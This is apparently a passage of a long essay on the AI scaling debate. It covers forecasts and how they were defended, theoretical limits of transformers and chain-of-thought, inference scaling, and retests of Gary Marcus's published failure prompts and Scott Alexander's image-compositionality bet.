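Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, is a clear example of the defence about timing. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be able to do everything radiologists do within five years. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in May 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He added that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. An economist told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. Hinton deserves credit for admitting a mistake in public, but he kept most of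 his original belief by maintaining that he was right about the direction.

"Almost right" fits how Dario Amodei of Anthropic defended a forecast about software. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026). That autumn he told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When pressed, he said that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and concluded that it had still not come true.

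The forecast looked much better a few months later. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei was off by a few months if he meant Anthropic's code, but by much more if he meant code in general. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, which graded the forecast F and estimated from industry surveys that AI produced about 40% of all code. That estimate is rough and comes from an odd source, but it is well below 90%.

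One commenter on Sotala's post argued that there had not yet been a fair test. GPT-4.5 had disappointed people who expected more from a larger model, but it had not received the long reasoning training that might bring out the benefits of its extra size. The commenter made this excuse testable by proposing to check whether the failures Sotala described persisted until late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026.

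It is harder to find a leading proponent who dismisses the exercise. The nearest match is the software developer Simon Willison. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes him as saying that he is not interested in whether language models are the "road to AGI" (human-level general AI), only in whether they are useful today. But Willison was not protecting a failed forecast, as someone who had raised money on the promise of AGI might be if they said the same thing.

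Marcus has used some of the same defences. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", without saying when. In June 2025 he wrote in Communications of the ACM that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that could not manage an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi. Seventeen months later Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

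Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it should not change many minds. He said that a brilliant mathematician had guided the model for months. He added that the work relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and that few fields outside mathematics allow such checking. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, and said that verifiable methods had helped mathematics most, "exactly as I predicted in 2024".

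These are fair points about how far the result will generalise. But Marcus had argued similarly about the Apple puzzles, when he called it a "huge vindication" that models could solve some of them by writing code, because code is symbolic. He counts both a model's failure without symbolic tools and its success with them as support for his view. Only success without the tools could count against it, and developers have little reason to remove them.

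### Telling bias from justified confidence

Honest people can use all of these defences, so we can learn little about someone from a single one. We can learn more from what they do over time, starting with whether they make forecasts that could fail. Amodei's forecast about code had a number and a date, though he left it unclear whose code he meant. Marcus's offer to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029 also had a date, and Musk never replied. "The next model will fix it" and "generative AI will soon flame out" are both too vague to be proved wrong.

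Equal scrutiny is harder to check from outside. Tetlock tested it by showing experts on the Soviet Union imaginary discoveries from the Kremlin's archives. The experts found more fault with the research when its conclusions contradicted their views. One could test it here by giving proponents and critics the design of a benchmark and asking them to list its flaws before revealing how the models scored.

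People who look for flaws in evidence only when they dislike its conclusion are easy to fool. After the Apple paper, many people shared a supposed rebuttal co-written with an AI model. Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* reported that the rebuttal was full of mathematical errors and that its creator had meant it as a joke. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes how many people amplified a woman's false claim to have debunked the Riemann proof, which the Lean community had verified.

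Changes of mind are the best evidence, and the clearest ones among insiders are by people who came to believe in scaling. Amodei at first assumed that the experts who doubted it knew better. Marcus thinks that insiders are now moving the other way. In *Fortune* he wrote that the first signs of a wall came from industry figures such as the investor Marc Andreessen, in November 2024. A year later, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus wrote that more and more major figures had come round to his view. He cited a keynote by Rich Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" is that general methods using more computation beat methods built on human knowledge.

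Some of these people may not be converts. Sutton has serious concerns about current systems, but he maintains that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Marcus's essay about the wall, but he had no belief in scaling to give up. By Marcus's own account, LeCun already agreed in May 2022 that scale alone was unlikely to be enough.

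The silence of the others doesn't show much. Models have kept improving, so people who expected improvement have had less to retract than people who expected it to stop.

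## The view that new methods, not size alone, removed the limits

Successive models differ in more than size. Some researchers accept that newer models have overcome many reported limits, but attribute much of this progress to new ways of training and using models. If they are right, critics could be correct that a bigger model of the same kind would still fail, and proponents could be correct that the failure would soon be gone. Theorists have come close to proving both claims in one case.

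### A limit with a proof

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer sends every token of a text through the same fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets each token draw on information from others, and the network processes all the tokens at once. This makes it practical to train transformers on a massive scale. But because the number of layers is fixed, the model can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces its next token, however long the question is.

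Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what transformers can compute when they answer at once. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can had assumed infinitely precise numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal instead assumed precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so the network can't store a long text in a single number. They showed that a circuit of fixed depth can imitate any such transformer. Each gate in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length. Theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve $TC^0$.

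Complexity theorists widely conjecture that $TC^0$ leaves out many problems that ordinary programs solve quickly. If so, a transformer that answers without intermediate steps cannot reliably solve systems of linear equations, or decide whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given sentence, once the inputs are long enough. More precise arithmetic would not help, because *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the $TC^0$ limit to precision far beyond anything practical.

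The earlier example of tracking five cards through a list of swaps is a problem of this kind. Theorists conjecture that no $TC^0$ circuit can combine arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements of five objects. Extra layers help up to a point, because a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing two hundred swaps to one rearrangement in eight rounds. But each doubling of the list needs another round, so if the conjecture is true, a network with a fixed number of layers must fail at some length.

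Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and called this a potential inherent weakness of scaling. They also noted that their proof applies only to long enough inputs, so a real model might do well on short ones, and that it does not cover a model that can read its own earlier output.

### Writing out the steps

Researchers had already found that language models did better at arithmetic and logic puzzles when they wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) gave a mathematical reason for this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the model can store an intermediate result in the text and then run through all its layers again. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can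 carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for every token it writes.

The gain depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of length $n$. These results rest on standard conjectures and on small changes to the usual transformer design:

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $TC^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Little more; it still cannot tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
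| About $n$ | Also any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cards |
| Polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A proof of this sort shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might never find them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, therefore trained transformers on large amounts of artificial data for four tasks. One was modular addition, in which totals wrap round as they do on a clock. This task splits easily into parallel parts, and a one-layer network learned the simplest version without written steps. The other three were combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a logic circuit, which all seem to need one step after another. On these, networks needed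 only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise needed a great many or did not learn the task at all.

So the restriction was real, and a transformer that must answer immediately still has it. More parameters of the same kind would not have removed it, but researchers could work around it without abandoning transformers. Commercial-scale models showed the same contrast on Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

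Written steps cost something, though. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that real models can hold only a limited amount of text, such as 256,000 tokens. Size can substitute for some of the steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single layer that must apply a long chain of functions, one after another, to a value that can take $n$ forms. The number of written steps it needs grows at least as fast as

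$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention mechanisms in the layer, $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and $p$ is the precision of those numbers. Making $Hdp$ a hundred times larger lowers this minimum only tenfold.

### The slowdown of 2024

In late 2024 the industry's attention shifted from larger models towards longer reasoning. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor write in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Fortune quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities".

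Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known proponent of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now "back in the age of wonder and discovery". At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). Computation was still growing, he said, but data was not, because "we have but one internet". In 2025 he called for a return to "the age of research", a phrase that Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes alongside Hooker's similar argument.

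Narayanan and his co-authors thought it premature to declare the scaling of models dead. They were sure that laboratories had trained larger models without releasing them, but saw several possible explanations. A training run might have failed for technical reasons, the new model might not have been enough better than GPT-4 to release, or its developers might still have been trying to improve it. GPT-4 and its rivals had already used most of the readily available data, so further scaling needed new ideas, such as training on video, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tried them. The caution of Narayanan and his co-authors has held up well. Raschka was still arguing in 2026 that pretraining had not plateaued.

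GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a public test of a larger pretrained model without long reasoning training. On the capability index mentioned earlier, its lead over GPT-4o was less than half that of the reasoning model o3. So making the pretrained model larger still helped, but reasoning training seems to have helped more.

### What o1 changed

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Until then, people had mostly got models to write out their steps by asking them to or by showing them examples. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to correct answers, and o1 learned to produce long chains of reasoning by itself.

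Narayanan and colleagues found that o1 made large gains over GPT-4o in mathematics, physics and the law school admission test, smaller ones in biology and econometrics, and almost none in English. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because extra steps help when a problem requires many operations but can't supply a fact or an idiom that the model never learned.

The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether an AI agent can run the code published with a research paper and reproduce its results. The best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, but only 24% with o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. The benchmark's creators thought this would be fairly easy to fix, because the agent's instructions suited the older kind of model and, as far as they knew, developers had not yet trained reasoning models by letting them use tools and see the results. A year later, Willison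 (2025) judged that reasoning models had proved most valuable for using tools. These newer models still reasoned at length, so the weakness on CORE-Bench was not inherent in long reasoning.

Willison also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, on why models did not keep growing. According to Karpathy, reinforcement learning produced so much ability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute" meant for pretraining, and laboratories spent 2025 giving models of similar size much longer reinforcement learning runs. If he is right, the laboratories partly chose to slow the growth of pretraining because reinforcement learning gave better results for the money. That would make the slowdown weaker evidence of a limit to scaling than it seemed in late 2024.

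### Dividing the credit

Reasoning models use extra computation once during reinforcement learning and again each time they answer a question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effects of the two using results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

He compared two Anthropic models on the same tests. One was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, and the other was Sonnet 3.7, the reasoning model he assumed Anthropic had built from it. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against its output length and drew a line through them. He used the vertical gap between this line and the older model's score, at the same output length, to measure how much reinforcement learning had helped by itself. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

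| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's output, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same models and suggested that training and longer reasoning each accounted for about half of the gain. They had switched off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning to measure the effect of training, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this extra length.

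The comparison covers one pair of models and three tests, all with clear right answers. The two contributions also depend on each other. The 28 points came from longer reasoning, but as Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of it. Letting the older model write 30 times as much would probably have achieved far less. Although the percentages show where the extra computation went, they are not evidence that the new training method was unimportant.

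Ord worries that gains of this sort will become too expensive, because a company has to pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that costs can also rise because models are doing bigger tasks. Suppose a model does a task for $5 that a person would do for $100. If its successor does a $1,000 task for $50, the cost is ten times higher but still 5% of the human price. If the successor instead needs $50 for the original $100 task, the cost has risen to half the human price. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but this is a conjecture, because its graphs use made-up data to illustrate the distinction.

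Another way to divide the credit is to look at longer trends. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, cites Epoch AI's estimates in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Training computation had grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. The two multiply, so it was as if computation had grown twelvefold. Since they multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms:

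$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 4 + \ln 3} \approx 0.44$$

So algorithms contributed a little under half of the progress on this measure, which Ord rounds to about 40%. He also calculates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before. A jump of that size takes about three years if computation grows fourfold each year, or about 20 months if effective computation grows twelvefold.

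Ord thinks the underlying method is still inefficient. A better algorithm lets a laboratory reach the same loss with a third of the computation, but the next improvement still requires an enormous increase in computation. He describes the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". People learn without reading the entire internet, which suggests to him that much more efficient methods may exist. He also grants that a rich company may sensibly keep paying heavily for small gains in accuracy if a slightly more accurate model is worth vastly more money.

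Estimates like Epoch AI's are also incomplete, because they treat every new method as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Written steps do not fit that description very well. A transformer that has to answer in a single pass cannot follow long chains of swaps, however efficient its training becomes.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has led research on language models, goes further than Ord. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that recent progress owed as much to better optimisation as to computation. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion. Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters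 rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years.

She attributes this to cleaner data and to techniques that require little or no extra training computation. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, train it on people's preferences, let it write out its reasoning, connect it to tools and documents, or give it a longer input. She cites one estimate that improvements of this kind can help as much as increasing training computation 5 to 20 times. In her account, greater size mostly adds knowledge of rare things. Training reduces the average error, so a network learns common patterns early and needs much more capacity to learn the uncommon ones.

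In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she looks for future gains in inference computation, artificial training data that developers can adjust as they go, and better ways for people to work with models. She has a stake in this view. Fortune (2026) describes her company, Adaption Labs, as a significant bet against the industry's usual approach.

These comparisons are good evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, but weaker evidence against scaling, which also includes increasing training data and computation. A small model trained on much more text has been scaled in data. The newer models also benefited from what the field had learned since the older ones came out. One of the techniques on Hooker's list is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger and better one. Part of the small model's success therefore comes from the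 computation used to train the large one.

### Did "scaling" change its meaning?

In November 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a new scaling law" was emerging for inference computation. Weeks earlier, Sam Altman had described OpenAI's "religious level belief" that deep learning would keep getting predictably better with scale. Marcus responded to Nadella's announcement by accusing the industry of redefining "scaling". According to Marcus, the word used to mean that one could predict a model's performance from its size, data and training computation. Now there were supposedly three laws, for pretraining, later training and thinking time, and the claim had weakened to "I think it will get better, not sure how much". He added that GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at almost everything, while o1 improved on some problems and not others.

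Marcus exaggerates how much the original scaling law promised, because it predicted loss, not performance on tasks. Not every proponent changed the definition of scaling afterwards, since Aschenbrenner and de Freitas had both counted on more than size before o1 appeared. The charge of changing the definition is fairer against anyone who had said that larger pretraining runs would be enough and then claimed o1 as a success for that prediction.

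Proponents can reply that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also work better with more computation, so the basic idea has survived. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed its accuracy on difficult school mathematics rising smoothly with the computation used for each. Proponents also have theoretical support from *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), which proved that allowing even slightly more written steps always makes some new problems solvable. Roughly, transformers can solve some problems with $n^{1.01}$ steps that they can't solve with any fixed multiple of $n$. Written steps are therefore a computational resource in the same sense as a computer's running time. However, the theorem doesn't show that the problems requiring more steps are ones anyone cares about.

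It is harder to predict how much a given amount of extra computation will improve performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts a simple model that treats training and inference computation as interchangeable, so that doubling training computation makes up for halving inference computation. Under this model, longer reasoning would have the same diminishing returns as pretraining.

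OpenAI's chart doesn't settle the matter, because its horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers on them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that guessing at random can produce a similar line. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the chances of guessing their answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. If someone picks out the correct guesses, every tenfold increase in attempts will solve about 25 more problems, until the problems run out. Accuracy climbs steadily on such a chart even though the guesser never improves. Forethought suspects that o1 does better than this, but the published curve can't show by how much.

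Picking out the correct guesses is also a problem in practice. Narayanan and colleagues studied systems that generate solutions until a checker accepts one, and found that on realistic coding tasks with a slightly imperfect checker, performance could peak after about ten attempts and then fall. More attempts may not help because the checker also accepts some wrong solutions. If 1% of a model's solutions are right, and the checker accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of the accepted solutions will be right, however many attempts the model makes. Mathematics has proof checkers that do not make this sort of mistake, but many other subjects have nothing comparable.

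The reply to Marcus is correct that computation still matters, but the broader version of the scaling hypothesis predicts less than the original did. To make a forecast comparable to OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, researchers would have to name a test, a score and a cost per question before training a reasoning model.

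## Published lists of failures, tried again on later models

Gary Marcus publishes his prompts and the answers he got, so people have repeatedly been able to try his old questions on new models.

### Fifteen prompts

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 only continued text, so Marcus tested them by writing the start of a passage and letting the model finish it. In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave a later version of GPT-3 nine passages that GPT-2 had finished badly. He marked five answers as right and two as debatable. He then tried six passages from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article in which Marcus and Ernest Davis had shown the original GPT-3 failing. He gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on these.

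| Passage, in brief | Answer that Marcus published | Answer in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. The total is... | GPT-2: "five trophies" | "three" |
| Someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent... | GPT-2: "English" | "German" |
| Someone thirsty adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and... | GPT-3: drinks it and is "now dead" | takes a sip to check the taste |
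| Someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. The keys are now... | GPT-2: "on that old genie in a little tower in England" | "in my purse" |

By the stricter count for the first nine questions, the newer GPT-3 got 9.5 out of 15, or 63%. Alexander later asked a five-year-old the same questions, and the child got 73%.

The prompts had been public for up to two and a half years, so OpenAI could have trained the model on them. Alexander also tried his own variant of each prompt and concluded that OpenAI had not just fixed the published examples, but he gave no scores for the variants. He alone judged the answers, and he reported only one per prompt, though the model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

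The answers were harder to judge than the table suggests. In one passage, a lawyer due in court finds a stain on their suit trousers and remembers a clean, expensive bathing suit. The newer GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would normally be inappropriate. Alexander gave this answer half a mark, while Marcus printed it as an example that had "stood the test of time", meaning that the model still failed.

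Surge AI, which evaluates language models for their developers, gave five of the prompts to 15 people each. Six of the 15 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit. A third of the people who finished the sentences about growing up somewhere chose a language other than the obvious one, including Dothraki, from *Game of Thrones*, for someone from Mykonos. Half put the keys somewhere other than the pub. Nothing in these prompts indicates that they are logic problems, and people like to tell stories. That is a good reason to discount a few of Marcus's failures, though hardly the ones about the trophies or the fatal grape juice.

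### The full list

Davis objected at the time that Alexander had retried only failures, so Davis and Marcus ran their whole list on the newer model in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The 2020 version of GPT-3 had succeeded on 71 of 157 tests (45%), with most prompts tried at two settings. The 2022 version succeeded on 40 of 80 (50%), but failed some prompts that the older version had answered correctly. For example, when given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, the older version answered seven and the newer one answered five.

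On samples this small, a gain of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. If we treat the tests as independent, though they aren't quite, the results are compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to an 18-point gain. They are also compatible with Alexander's results. If the newer model had an even chance on every prompt, it would get at least four out of six right about 34% of the time.

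Davis and Marcus found that the newer model was much less likely to say something ridiculous and that its mistakes were subtler, but the tally doesn't show this progress because they graded strictly. For example, they counted an answer as a failure when it gave sensible advice to a diner who had soup and no spoon but ended by suggesting the diner ask for a fork.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, explain that they first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that got a reasonable answer. Every prompt left on the list had therefore produced a bad answer at least once. When a colleague ran the same prompts on GPT-3 itself, 45% of the answers were right. The game's version may have differed from the standard one, but nobody had built a better model in between. Someone who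 got the same score from a later model might have mistaken it for great progress.

Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless" in 2020 and firmly discouraged researchers from using the list to measure progress. Two years later they used it that way themselves, though they were replying to someone who had used six of its prompts. A proper test would take little effort. It would need the full list, a dozen answers to each prompt, and graders who don't know which model wrote each answer.

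### Was it size?

Alexander's model was probably no bigger than GPT-3, although he called it a "shiny new bigger version of GPT-3" and his essay's full title is *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. He had very likely used text-davinci-002, which was then OpenAI's current public version. When Davis and Marcus ran that model on the lawyer prompt, its answer began with almost the same 15 words as the one Alexander got. Marcus identifies that version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. Such training adjusts a model's existing parameters without adding any.

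*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the economist Gary Smith's suspicion that OpenAI got humanlike answers by hiring people to write them. Instruction training works roughly this way, in that people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. This training would make a retest invalid only if the examples included the test questions or close copies.

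Informal evidence suggests that size mattered in the first round. GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and an early user reported that even the original GPT-3 handled Marcus's GPT-2 examples well when the user framed them as questions to Stephen Hawking. In the second round, the new training method is the likelier cause of the improvement, which fits the earlier evidence that size was only one of the things improving models.

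In 2023 a reader of Alexander's essay gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts, told it to complete each in at most 50 words, and judged every answer correct. Someone objected that the prompts were by then almost certainly in the training data. The tester had reworded a couple of them and seen no drop in performance. Another reader pointed out that the blog posts containing the prompts mostly gave wrong answers, so a model that copied them would have repeated the mistakes. But Alexander's essay had also printed the right answers, with a tick beside each. A couple of reworded prompts are too few to show how much GPT-4's results depended on prior exposure to the originals.

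A third round came in early 2025, after Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every American state with its population, area and median household income. GPT-4o, the model behind the free version, left some states out. One of his critics gave the same request to o1, a model that can check its work before answering, and it listed all 50. The critic then tried some of the follow-ups that GPT-4o had got wrong, such as counting the vowels in each name, and saw none of the errors Marcus had found.

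Marcus and Davis, who regarded the published prompts only as symptoms, easily found new failures in June 2022. When GPT-3 was told that Sally's cow had died and asked when it would be alive again, it reasoned step by step that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and answered nine months. Davis collected more failures from the same weeks in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He admitted to some cherry-picking and left out about ten correct answers about one story, but said that GPT-3 had still failed most of the prompts he tried.

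### The image bet

Compositionality is the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and the relations between them. DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, was poor at it. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI compared it to a "bag-of-words model", which represents the words present but not how they fit together.

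Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of this. A reader called Vitor thought that the mistakes showed the lack of an internal model of the world, and that solving the problem properly might be as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100. In June 2025 the best available image generator would get ten attempts at each of five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
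- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if at least one picture in ten was right in every detail for three of the five scenes. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

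Three months later Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he judged that it had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Readers objected, and Surge AI's raters passed only the cat image. In the other two, the bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited for later models.

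| Date | Model | Scenes right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (another user) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander, with Gwern confirming the win) |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a user gave Imagen 3 a higher mark than Alexander did. The user failed only the raven image, while Alexander also failed the fox image because the fox had no lipstick.

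Alexander won, but not quite as he had expected. In *My Bet*, he had predicted that "in a year or two" OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger, otherwise basically the same, and able to solve all these problems. DALL-E 3 came out on schedule but got two of the five scenes right. Other people were overconfident too. In *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but no model won the bet that year. The model that eventually won, GPT-4o, is a chatbot that also makes pictures, not just a larger DALL-E. OpenAI has not published its size, so we know from the bet that the failures went away, but not whether size removed them.

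The terms were also lenient. Suppose a generator gets each scene right only one time in ten. With ten attempts, it has about a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture of a given scene, and about a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five scenes, which was enough to win the bet. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. According to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, which Alexander published in July 2025, it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. The hypothetical generator would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that.

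### What winning proved

Alexander opened that essay by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". The next day Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that developers can train a model on many variations of any known problem, and that these five prompts had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture the man had both arms, the bear had only two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

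Edwin Chen of Surge AI expressed a similar doubt before anyone had won, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. He expected Alexander to win by 2025 but wondered how well such undetailed prompts measured image understanding. Alexander reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox wearing lipstick together with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven carrying a key. He compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind.

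Marcus's stage is harder than the scenes in the bet because it has more parts, and the model will rarely have seen most of them. The number of parts could explain much of the failure. If GPT-4o drew each character correctly 80% of the time, it would get all five right in only a third of its pictures, and it would fail four times in a row about one time in five. That would be a problem of reliability, like the errors that compound over long tasks, and wouldn't show that the model cannot combine parts at all.

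Davis's tests are better for separating the two explanations, because most of them involve one strange object at a time. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated 17 prompts he had given ChatGPT eight months earlier. He allowed three tries at each and corrected ChatGPT after every mistake. He included the prompts that had worked before, so he could have detected deterioration. ChatGPT failed 11 of the 17 prompts in November 2024 and four in July 2025. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but it still gave an aeroplane ordinary wings as well as an eagle's, and it drew the chain wrong on a bicycle without wheels. It also failed a new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned.

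This is the most convincing of the retests because a critic ran it and did not limit his list to the failures. He wrote that ChatGPT had improved "very substantially". The newer model may have been trained on the prompts, but they dated from autumn 2022 and ChatGPT had failed most of them two years later, so publishing a prompt is evidently not enough by itself to make later models answer it correctly.

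### Errors in 2026, and a question for 2028

Image generators improved again in 2026. Marcus had once used the prompt "horse rides astronaut" as a test, and early generators tended to draw an astronaut riding a horse instead. In April, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle.

It could still make an error that a child would not make. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026) asked for crowded puzzle pictures with a hidden raccoon and could not find the raccoon in one of them. Another user asked ChatGPT to circle it, and ChatGPT returned the picture with a red circle around a raccoon that had not been there before. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.5, which Willison covered in September 2026, so this example no longer comes from the newest model.

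Marcus's own examples have become harder. In 2020 he could make a model fail by asking it to add one to two. Later, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he examined a labelled drawing of a bicycle in which the label for the rear brake pointed at a gear and the label for a spoke pointed at nothing. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and got one with its rear gear mechanism stuck in the back wheel. These errors support his view that the model doesn't understand how the parts work, but he conceded that the average person could not complete the task either.

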